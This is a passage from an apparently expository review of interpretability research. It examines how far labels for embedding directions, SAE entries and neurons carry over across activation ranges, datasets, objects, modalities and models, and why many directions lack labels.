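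Sometimes we can avoid decoding by changing real pictures and measuring the projection. In the DINOv3 experiment, two SAE entries both decoded to pictures of strawberries. The author then gave the model pictures of strawberries that differed in size and number. One entry responded most to a single large strawberry and the other to many small ones. Slicing the large strawberry reduced the first entry's activation from 0.51 to 0.07, so that entry also depended on the strawberry being whole. The decoded pictures had suggested that one entry was for a single strawberry and the other for many, but they could not show whether number, size or wholeness mattered.

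## How far does a direction's meaning extend?

The evidence for a label usually comes from the highest-scoring items in one collection, run through one model, but people tend to apply the label much more widely. Colour directions extend well to new objects in several models, and dimensions that group pictures into familiar categories often reappear in separately trained networks. Labels are less reliable for items with middling or negative scores, and for new collections of text. A single direction can't represent some properties, such as hue.

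### From the top examples to the rest of the scale

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that labels each SAE entry by showing a language model 40 short texts that activate it and asking what they have in common. If the texts are only the strongest examples, the labels tend to be concise and specific, but they miss much of what else activates the entry. Sampling evenly from ten bands between the weakest and strongest activations can produce labels too broad to be useful.

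Researchers test a label by having a second language model use it to predict which texts activate the entry. The test has to include texts that don't, because a typical entry is active in fewer than 1 in 10,000 contexts. Suppose a label fits 90 percent of the active texts and 1 percent of the others. In a million random texts, 100 of them active, it would fit 90 active texts and about 10,000 inactive ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the texts it fits would activate the entry. The label would still look accurate in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

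A label's accuracy at low activations also depends on how researchers found the entry. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared SAEs with transcoders, which are similar networks that predict the output of one part of a model from that part's input. The labels of transcoder entries stayed more accurate at low activations than those of SAE entries.

Units in image classifiers can have different labels at different levels of activation. Network Dissection labels a unit using only the top 0.5 percent of its activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided all the non-zero activations into groups from low to high and found the best label for each group, allowing combinations such as "A but not B". The labels changed from group to group, and lowering the cut-off favoured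 some kinds of concept over others. A unit that seems uninterpretable at its highest activations may have a clear label at lower ones.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. For each concept, a neuron's values roughly follow a bell curve, and different concepts have different averages. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on texts about politics and 1 on texts about sport, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. Most political texts score between 2.2 and 3.8, and most sports texts between 0.2 and 1.8. The top examples would all be political, even though middling values would be a good sign of sport. Middling examples can also expose errors. In one demonstration in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), these examples revealed a known bias that the strongest examples did not.

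Negative values are even harder to interpret, because a label for one end of a direction doesn't determine what lies at the other. The opposite of "red" could be green, or everything that isn't red. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose highest values come from text about positive and negative polarity and from code with minus signs. Its lowest values come from phrases about time, especially with "until". Someone who looked only at the positive end might call it a negation neuron, but its value is −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817".

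Most ICA components of word vectors seem to have a clear meaning at only one end. But *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found neurons whose negative values separate similar inputs with different grammar.

Reversing a direction may not reverse its effect. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) found that multiplying neurons by negative numbers reversed the effect on one property of the generated proteins. But it increased molecular weight whether the neurons were labelled "low" or "high".

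### From one text collection to another

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the term "interpretability illusion" for a problem they found in BERT. The top sentences for a neuron can suggest one clear concept in one collection and a different, equally clear concept in another. Directions that combine several neurons have the same problem. A toy model with two numbers per sentence shows how this can happen:

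| Sentence | Collection | Stored vector | Projection on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population of a town | Wikipedia | (4, 3) | 4 |
| The history of a bridge | Wikipedia | (1, 3) | 1 |
| Someone bursting into laughter | Novels | (4, −3) | 4 |
| Someone crossing a room | Novels | (1, −3) | 1 |

A researcher who used only Wikipedia might label this direction "population figures", while one who used only novels might label it "laughter". Each label would accurately describe the top sentences in its own collection, because the two collections have different clusters at the far end of the same direction.

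Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to this clustering and partly to the small fraction of possible English sentences that any collection covers. They call a direction's concept global if it holds in all text, dataset-level if it holds throughout one collection, and local if it holds only in a small region of the embedding space. Most of the word trends they measured seem to have been dataset-level at best, since few held in both novels and Wikipedia.

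It is unclear how common the illusion is in newer models. Two later papers use the phrase "interpretability illusion" for other problems, and neither repeats the BERT experiment. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues respond to the claim that swapping part of a model's internal activity between two inputs can give misleading explanations. They argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also rules out good explanations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) is about simplified versions of a model that may not behave like the original on new data.

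Some labels for the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't be tested on a new collection of text because the entry is almost never active there. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with about 131,000 entries, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, over 10 million tokens of web text. On average, 15 percent of the entries in each layer never activated, and 30 percent activated at most 200 times. On a collection closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 1 and 15 percent. In a smaller SAE with about 16,000 entries, around 10 percent activated fewer than 200 times on the web text. Larger SAEs seem to contain more entries that are specific to their training data. These results don't show that the labels change between collections.

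### From one object to another

People use "red" for a fire engine, for hair that is closer to orange, and for wine that is closer to purple. A single "red" direction would have to work for all three despite the differences in both colour and object.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested whether colour directions carry over from simple shapes to photographs. They used Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, three models that can answer questions about pictures. In each, an image network turns a picture into a grid of 256 vectors, which then go into a language model. To get a direction for each of six colours, the team averaged the vectors from pictures of a single coloured shape, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. They used only one exact shade per colour.

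To change colour *A* to colour *B* in a photograph, they replaced every vector *h* in the grid with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*_A)*v*_A + (*h*·*v*_A)*v*_B,

where *v*_A and *v*_B are the two colour directions. This removes the part of *h* that lies along *v*_A and adds the same amount along *v*_B. If red is (1, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 1, 0), a patch stored as (3, 1, 5) becomes (0, 4, 5). A patch with no redness stays the same.

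They tried this on 60 photographs, changing each one to the five other colours, and checked whether the model named the new colour. For comparison, they also used directions from linear probes, and a version of the probes restricted to the main axes of variation among them:

| Source of the direction | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of coloured shapes | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
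| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Restricted probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |

The averaged directions worked well on real objects with varied lighting and shades, which is good evidence that one direction per colour covers many objects. The probes' poor results fit the point by Yao and colleagues that a vector for reading a property may be the wrong one to add. But the experiment counted a change as successful if the model named the new colour, so it didn't test whether the rest of the model's description stayed the same.

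A stricter version used pictures of several shapes. The model had to stop reporting the original shape, such as a red square, start reporting the target, such as a blue triangle, and still report a third shape correctly. With averaged directions, Qwen met all three conditions 78 percent of the time, Gemma 75 percent and InternVL 36 percent.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what an embedding space must look like for readouts to work on combinations they were never trained on. If a redness readout has seen only cars and shirts, for example, when will it also work on hair? They proved that, under idealised conditions, every embedding must be a sum with one vector per concept:

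embedding of red hair = *u*(red) + *u*(hair).

The change from brown to red must also be perpendicular to the change from car to hair. Otherwise, changing the object would change the redness score, and readouts trained on different objects would give different results. The proof covers concepts with two values each. It makes the demanding assumption that readouts trained on different valid sets of combinations give identical probabilities.

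In such a space, the step from brown to red is the same for every object. Suppose a model stores a brown car as (1, 4) and a red car as (3, 4), a step of (2, 0). If brown hair is at (1, 1), red hair should be at (3, 1). If red hair is at (2, 2) instead, the step is (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the step for cars. Red hair would still score higher than brown hair along the car direction, but the gap would be only half the gap between the two cars.

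Embeddings from real models are only partly additive. Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on controlled sets of pictures, such as simple shapes in every combination of size, position and colour. Sums of per-concept vectors explained about 40 to 60 percent of the relevant variation, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. The average similarity between directions was about 0.54 for changes in the same concept and about 0.1 for changes in different concepts. The models with the most additive embeddings also had the most accurate readouts on unseen combinations, which supports the theory, though this is only a correlation.

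CLIP can misidentify objects when it mixes colour with object identity. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) found that a version of CLIP recognised fruit with 81 percent accuracy in ordinary photographs but 51 percent when the fruit had unusual colours. For instance, the vector for an image of a yellow aubergine moved towards the vector for the word "lemon". The "lemon" vector probably includes some yellowness, so changing a fruit's colour can change which name fits best.

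A shared colour direction has another limit, which is that it can't indicate which object has the colour. If embeddings are sums, then

(car + red) + (ball + black) = (car + black) + (ball + red).

If embeddings meet certain reasonable-sounding conditions, a picture of a red car beside a black ball would have the same embedding as a picture of a black car beside a red ball. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves a version of this. For such embeddings, a high redness score would mean only that something in the picture is red.

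Actual CLIP embeddings contain more than such a sum. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), linear classifiers identified the attributes of particular objects with about 90 percent accuracy in pictures of two objects, but accuracy fell to around 60 percent in crowded scenes. For text, it stayed above 80 percent.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) explains where this information comes from by splitting CLIP's embeddings of scenes into components for single concepts, such as "red", and components for whole objects, such as "red cube". Subtracting the concept components from image embeddings reduced accuracy at recognising concepts from 94 to 5 percent, but accuracy at recognising objects fell only from 96 to 85 percent. So CLIP has attribute directions that are shared across objects, as well as separate information about particular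 combinations, and the embeddings of a red car and a red cube differ by more than the difference between "car" and "cube".

### Between images and text

CLIP's training places pictures near their captions, so we might expect a "red" direction to respond to both red cars and the words "a red car". Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested this with sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, another image-text model. They gave each dictionary entry a modality score,

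average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on texts).

An entry that averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on texts has a score of 0.9. Most entries scored close to 0 or 1, meaning that they responded almost only to text or almost only to images. This was true of nearly all the most heavily used entries.

The directions of these entries are less specific to images or texts than their activations are. The team tested how well projections on each direction could classify inputs as images or texts. Many directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than guessing.

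This apparent contradiction arises because an SAE keeps only the highest-scoring entries for each input. Suppose texts about buses score around 0.30 on a "bus" direction, and pictures of buses score around 0.25. If an entry needs a score of 0.28 to be kept, it will be active for the texts but not for the pictures. The direction tracks buses in both, but someone who looked only at the SAE's activations would call it a text concept.

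Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked for pairs of entries that connect a picture to its caption. Their "bridge score" for an image entry *i* and a text entry *j* is

*B*ᵢⱼ = (average of *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ over matching pairs) × (*d*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ),

where *z*ᵢ is the activation of entry *i* on the image, *z*ⱼ is the activation of entry *j* on its caption, and *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are their directions. The score is high only if the two entries tend to be active together and point in similar directions. High-scoring pairs often formed clusters of related concepts, with several image entries linked to several text entries.

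The bridge score doesn't show whether two linked entries mean exactly the same thing. An image entry for beaches and a text entry for holidays could score well if captions often mention holidays and the two directions are fairly similar. Still, the results suggest that we should test whether a direction's meaning extends from images to text by projecting both onto it, rather than by relying on which SAE entries are active.

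### Between separately trained models

Mahner and colleagues compared 162 vision models to find out which derived dimensions reappear in other networks. They derived 50 non-negative dimensions per model, or 8,100 in total, using 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object.

Each dimension is a list of 22,248 scores, one per photograph. The team measured agreement between two dimensions as the squared cosine similarity of their lists. For every pair of models, they matched the 50 dimensions of one with the 50 of the other, one to one, to maximize total agreement. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models. If there were only two other models, with cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average would be (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. Unrelated lists of non-negative numbers are also somewhat similar by this measure, so the team used randomly shuffled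 lists to adjust the universality scores. After the adjustment, shuffled lists should have a universality of about 0.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate fits to the same model don't agree perfectly, which limits how high a score can realistically be, and the most universal dimension reached 64 percent of that limit. Repeating the analysis with ObjectNet, a collection of objects in cluttered scenes and at odd angles, largely preserved the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.81).

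To find out what the dimensions mean, the team selected 1,059 representative ones and showed people the top 64 photographs for each. People said whether the photographs shared an object or idea ("semantic"), a visual appearance ("visual"), both or neither. They rated 78 percent of the least universal dimensions as "neither", compared with 4 percent of the most universal. They rated 80 percent of the most universal dimensions as either semantic or both. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same regardless of universality.

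This test uses only the top-scoring items, but another measure used every photograph. If a dimension represents an idea such as "animal" or "food", its scores should differ between kinds of object and vary little among the 12 photographs of one kind. Differences between kinds accounted for about 78 percent of the variance in the most universal tenth of dimensions, while differences within a kind, such as colour, texture or viewpoint, accounted for about 71 percent in the least universal tenth.

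So a label like "animal" is more likely to carry over to another model than one like "stringy". The labels still need checking in each model, because a dimension can match well overall and have odd exceptions, such as the cages that scored high on VGG-16's "animal" dimension. The choice of photographs may also favour semantic dimensions. Both collections show everyday objects, and having 12 pictures of each kind makes it easy to find dimensions that group objects by kind.

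Universal dimensions are no more important to the models than other dimensions. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much less accurately the remaining ones described the similarities between photographs. This loss of accuracy had almost no correlation with universality (0.01). The dimensions that people couldn't interpret therefore contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure as the ones they could.

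The team found no single cause of universality. It was unrelated to a model's size or its accuracy on ImageNet, and it didn't differ significantly between architectures, training sets or self-supervised methods, though some of these comparisons were too small to rule out large effects. Among nine models trained on the same pictures with different objectives, the objective accounted for an estimated 38 percent of the variation in universality, but this wasn't statistically significant. In a group of networks that differed only in their training task, recognising objects and scenes produced more universal dimensions than tasks such as removing noise.

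Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting human similarity judgements (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects (0.74). In odd-one-out choices between three pictures, the more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted people's answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. This suggests that models and people group objects in related ways, but the difference between the two halves is modest.

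Researchers disagree about how similar separately trained models are. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", models become more alike as they get larger, even when some learn from images and others from text. Mahner and colleagues cite two challenges to this kind of view. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that wider and deeper networks can inflate measures of similarity, and that models are alike mainly in which items are close neighbours. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with similar behaviour can have very different internal representations.

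Neither challenge contradicts the 162-model study. Its similarity measure produces dimensions that mostly describe groups of close neighbours, and Gröger and colleagues expect models to share this kind of structure. The model-specific dimensions also matter as much as the universal ones, so two models could share a recognisable "animal" dimension and still differ greatly in the rest of their representations.

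### Properties that need more than one direction

Some labels fail to extend because the property's values don't lie along a straight line. Hue, for example, runs in a circle, so it needs at least two directions. On a colour wheel with red at 0 degrees, yellow is at 60 and magenta at 300. Both have a cosine of 0.5, so a "redness" score based on the cosine is the same for both. A second score based on the sine separates them, with 0.87 for yellow and −0.87 for magenta.

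Choosing a better single direction would not help, even if the model bends the circle through thousands of dimensions. Let *f*(*θ*) be the projection of hue *θ* on any direction, and assume that small changes in hue make only small changes to the embedding. Now consider the difference between opposite hues,

*g*(*θ*) = *f*(*θ*) − *f*(*θ* + 180°).

Let *g* be the difference between a hue's projection onto a direction and the projection of the opposite hue. As the hue moves round the colour wheel, *g* varies continuously and changes sign after half a turn, so somewhere in between it must be zero, where two opposite hues have the same projection. No single direction can therefore measure hue all the way round, though one can still be useful for telling red from cyan.

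Image models do arrange hue in this way. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) applied PCA to the compressed pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion works with. One axis followed intensity, and two others formed a rough circle of hues. But one of the colour channels also carries information about shape when the pictures are grey, according to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026).

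Savietto and colleagues computed directions for 100 evenly spaced hues and found that they formed a closed ring in all three of their models. The spacing along the ring was uneven. Hues that English speakers call "green" were bunched together, so a given change in hue moved the embedding less within green than across the boundary between two colour names. The similarities between hues were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations of at least 0.93. These similarities also predicted how confident a model was when choosing the closest match to a colour (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) better than distance on the colour wheel did (0.60 to 0.66).

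The spacing of colours varies more across a wider range of models. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) found that a small change in colour could have a large or small effect on an embedding depending on the starting hue and the direction of the change, so "slightly redder" doesn't correspond to a fixed step even within one model. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compared eleven models with human colour categories. A version of CLIP had a correlation with people of 0.40 for flat patches of colour and 0.56 for shaded spheres, while a model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures had a correlation of about 0.67 for both.

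Text models can also represent cyclical ideas as circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be split into separate directions. By their definition, a two-dimensional feature can be split if rotating its axes can make the two coordinates statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or if it consists of parts that never occur together, like labels for different dog breeds. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are not independent, because if the cosine is 0.5, the sine can only be 0.87 or −0.87.

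They searched for such features by grouping SAE entries with similar directions. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many overlapping entries, so someone who labels them one at a time may miss the circle. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles with the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order.

Next, they tested whether models use these circles by asking them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" On a circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the next, and moving two days forward from Saturday wraps round to Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the same weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly.

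The researchers then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's output for that word. This is strong evidence that the models use the circle to answer these questions. But having a circle isn't enough to answer them reliably, since GPT-2 also has one and got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

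The meaning of the points between two days is less clear. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models and reached a different conclusion.

In Llama, stating the time of day moved a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation between hours, 99.8 percent lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. The researchers then gave the model sentences that ended just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation of "Wednesday" halfway towards the next day barely changed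 the hour the model predicted. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the plane, based on the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the representation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday, the representations formed seven clusters with gaps between them. The circle therefore seems to contain seven separate states in calendar order, and the curve joining them comes from the researchers' fitting method.

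Hue is continuous, unlike weekdays, so a picture can show any colour between yellow and green. The 100 hues that Savietto and colleagues tested fill in the ring, though unevenly. Other researchers have proposed curved representations of numbers, places and dates. For each, researchers would need to check that real inputs fall between the points used to fit the curve, and that moving between those points changes the model's output gradually.

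## Why do so many directions still have no label?

Some directions have no label because they track nothing coherent. Others do track something, but no short phrase describes it, or the labelling method used the wrong examples. These cases are hard to tell apart because automatic systems write most labels for large dictionaries of directions, and they usually produce a phrase even for an incoherent direction.

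### How automatic labelling works

To label a direction, one language model usually generates a phrase from examples that activate it, and another tests how well the phrase predicts activations on new examples, as in the system by Paulo and colleagues.

For images, the first model usually receives the pictures with the highest average activation across all positions. A photograph of a kitchen contains many things that an entry could respond to, so some researchers black out the inactive patches or overlay a heat map, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), which labels features in a model that takes both pictures and text, bases each label on at most five top examples. In early results, adding heat maps typically raised the labels' F1 score by about 0.2.

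F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the examples fitting the label that activate the direction. Recall is the share of the activating examples that fit the label. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a direction is active on 200 of 10,000 photographs, and the top 20 all show lemons. Here are three possible labels:

| Label | Photographs it fits | Active photographs it fits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
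|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Citrus fruit | 180 | 150 | 83% | 75% | 0.79 |
| Fruit | 650 | 190 | 29% | 95% | 0.45 |

The label "lemon" fits all of the top 20 photographs but misses 160 of the 200 on which the direction is active. Most of those 160 show oranges, limes and grapefruit. "Fruit" misses only 10, but it also fits 460 photographs on which the direction is inactive.

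The scores depend heavily on the test examples. If the only active examples in the test are the top 20, "lemon" gets a nearly perfect score. If the test uses 50 active photographs from the whole range and 50 random inactive ones, "fruit" scores higher than "citrus fruit" (an F1 of 0.95 against 0.86) because few random photographs show fruit of any kind. If the inactive photographs all show apples or bananas, "fruit" drops to 0.64 while "citrus fruit" stays at 0.86.

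*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests for labels that are too narrow or too broad. One language model writes each label from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. Another model tests the label on different articles. The test includes up to 50 examples in which the labelled entry is inactive but an entry with a similar direction is active. These examples play the same role as the apples and bananas.

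Another way to test a label is to have a model write new examples from it and check whether they activate the direction. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that this penalises labels that are too broad, whereas checking a label against known active examples penalises labels that are too narrow. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the older method of having a model predict activation values from the label takes little compute but misses many kinds of bad label.

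An accurate label may still fit many other directions equally well. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) used short video clips to test descriptions of features in models that control robots. Each score was the chance that a description fits a random clip where the feature is active better than a random clip where it is inactive. The average was 0.76, and guessing would give 0.5. One description scored 0.97, but descriptions from other features scored 0.92 on the same clips, because several features on that task had similar descriptions, all about moving an object. Another description scored 0.42, worse than guessing. With about 24 clips per test, each score is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so the paper treats individual descriptions as hypotheses.

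### How much of an image embedding FALCON could label

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, tried to label the stored coordinates in the final layers of image models such as SimCLR and DINO, which learn without labels. Their method, FALCON, has four steps:

1. Find the ImageNet photographs on which the coordinate exceeds a high threshold, and crop each one to the region that most affects the coordinate.
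2. Use CLIP to find the five closest captions for each crop in a collection of about 400 million.
3. For each word, take its best CLIP similarity among the captions of each crop, counting 0 if the word is absent, and average over the crops.
4. Find photographs that resemble the first group on all the other coordinates but score low on this one, and discard any words that also describe them.

The last step makes the labels more specific. For one SimCLR coordinate, the highest-scoring words were "white" and "dog", but both also described the low-scoring photographs. Discarding those two words left "shaggy", "coat", "corded" and "komondor", a breed of dog with a corded coat.

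Human raters judged 84 percent of FALCON's words relevant. Raters also chose the best of three labels for each of 115 coordinates. They picked FALCON's label 86 percent of the time, the description generated by MILAN 13 percent of the time, and Network Dissection's label almost never. The comparison favours FALCON because it selects words that fit the high-scoring photographs and not the low-scoring ones, and raters had to choose labels by the same criterion.

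Kalibhat and colleagues report that individual coordinates can explain less than 20 percent of the representation space. This figure is the share of coordinates that exceed the threshold on more than 10 photographs, roughly a fifth. It does not measure how often a phrase fits. More coordinates would qualify with a lower threshold or a larger collection of photographs.

Some coordinates that passed still had no visible theme. In DINO, coordinate 188 was high for both mushrooms and water towers, coordinate 763 for fly agaric mushrooms and coral, and coordinate 1927 for rockets and morel mushrooms. Pairs of coordinates often had a clearer theme. Photographs that scored high on both 763 and 1927 showed only morels, while those that scored high on both 763 and 1007 showed coral reefs.

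To find such groups automatically, Kalibhat and colleagues listed the coordinates above the threshold for each photograph and put photographs with the same list together. They kept a group if more than 10 photographs shared it and those photographs were similar on average, as measured by CLIP. They found that groups could explain a much larger part of the space than single coordinates could.

We would expect this if many properties lie along directions that combine several coordinates. But requiring two coordinates to be high also confines the photographs to a smaller region of the space, where they tend to be more alike anyway. Pairs of random directions might therefore also look clearer than single ones, and comparing the coordinate pairs with random pairs would show how much of the improvement comes from the coordinates themselves.

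### When no word fits

A unit can lack a label because of the list of concepts used to label it. Network Dissection, for example, can only choose labels from Broden's list. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which uses crowdsourced ratings to compare labelling methods, mostly tested the later layers of ImageNet classifiers. It notes that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers, or on models trained to recognise places, because Broden's concepts suit them better.

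Letting a model write any phrase removes this limit but makes the labels harder to check. *Beyond Top Activations* warns that crowdsourced raters may prefer simple descriptions to accurate ones that require specialist knowledge. People also disagree about properties that have no standard names, as they did about the textures in AlexNet's early layers.

Some features are easy to mislabel because no ordinary word describes them. Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 entries on the patch vectors of DINOv2 (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2026). For many ImageNet classes, one of the entries most useful for classification was active across the picture except on the object itself. Anyone who saw only the heat maps would probably mislabel it "background". But when the researchers removed the object and left the background, the activation disappeared. The entry seems to track something like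 "the object is in this picture, but not here", and the team named it "Elsewhere". They caution that it might instead reflect evidence about the object that the model spreads over other patches.

### When one phrase has to cover several properties

If a direction responds to several unrelated properties, a short label will leave some of them out. Shi and colleagues report that annotators in the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across four text collections.

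It is less clear how common such mixtures are in newer models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, argues that most apparent mixtures are related properties that a neuron picked up as training went on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

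In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative ends of neurons) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to newer models and better tools. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because the labelling tool used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

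These figures are evidence against the view that most neurons are too mixed to interpret. But Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. In a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on those labs' unpublished architectures. The figures also come from neurons inside a language model, so they do not imply that the coordinates of CLIP's output or of word vectors are readable.

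Even a simple property can be hard to label correctly if two entries share it. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, one entry is active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own entry. The label "words starting with sta" is almost right for the first entry, and few tests would include the one word that shows the error. Researchers call this absorption because the specialised entry takes over part of the broader property. A word can therefore start with "sta" even when the "sta" entry is inactive.

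### Rare features and unstable dictionaries

Rare features are hard to label because there are so few examples. For the median entry in Shin and Kim's dictionary, a test with 50 active examples would need about 5 million sentences, more than their whole training collection.

An SAE may also never learn a rare feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies of SAEs in language research, describes a simulation with 128 known features. One training method recovered all of them when its settings covered the full range of feature frequencies, but only 3.9 percent with the wrong frequency settings. Training on specialised text, or giving unusual examples more weight, can help with rare features.

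The number of active entries also affects how many features an SAE recovers. In the same study, another common type of SAE recovered 98.4 percent of the features with 20 active entries per input, but only 23.4 percent with 50. Nobody knows the true features of real embeddings, so researchers can't directly check whether they chose the right number.

Training an ordinary SAE twice on the same embeddings can also produce different dictionary entries. If an entry appears in only one run, its label may describe an accident of training. Fel and colleagues made runs more consistent by requiring every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings, with no negative weights, which also keeps the directions close to the data. To make this practical, they built the directions from 128,000 cluster centres. An entry can still have the wrong label even if it recurs in every run.

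Larger dictionaries often split a property into narrower ones. An entry for citrus fruit might become separate entries for lemons, oranges and limes, each needing its own label. Neurons seem to split similarly. Cammarata found that a small image model may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has neurons for particular kinds. There may therefore be no single correct list of labels, even for embeddings that represent the same properties.

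### The part that no entry explains

An SAE reconstructs an embedding only approximately. The SAE that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 explained a little over 88 percent of the variance, so even perfect labels for all 32,000 entries would leave almost 12 percent of the variance undescribed. That remainder could contain readable properties.

This remainder also complicates experiments that test a label by editing an entry. As before, let *x* be the embedding, *z* the SAE's activations, *D* the dictionary and *b* the learned vector it adds. The unexplained part is

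*e* = *x* − (*Dz* + *b*).

Suppose we change the activations to *z*′. If we replace *x* with *Dz*′ + *b*, we also delete *e*, and any change in the model's output could be due to either edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding *e* back:

*x*′ = *Dz*′ + *b* + *e* = *x* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*).

For example, suppose *x* is (3, 1.3) and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 1). Switching off an entry that contributes (3, 0) should give (0, 1.3), but decoding the edited activations alone gives (0, 1), which also changes the second number. Adding back the reconstruction error *e*, here (0, 0.3), restores that number, although the result may still be unlike any embedding the model normally produces.

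### Which causes are most common?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to find out why automatic labels fail for 16,384 SAE entries from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The "sta" entry comes from this study. Three automatic systems had written labels for each entry. Three interpretability researchers then spent about two hours each comparing labels with examples. Each sorted between 85 and 106 entries into final categories by hand, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest:

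| Category | Number of entries (range across the three researchers) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labels fit | 7,319–8,403 | 45–51% |
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123–7,613 | 43–46% |
| Labels miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70–1,187 | 0.4–7% |
| Labels miss the context, such as a topic or tone | 243–731 | 1–4% |
| Two entries split one property arbitrarily | 18–57 | 0.1–0.3% |

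At face value, most failures come from the SAE rather than the systems that write the labels, so better labelling would help with only a small share of entries.

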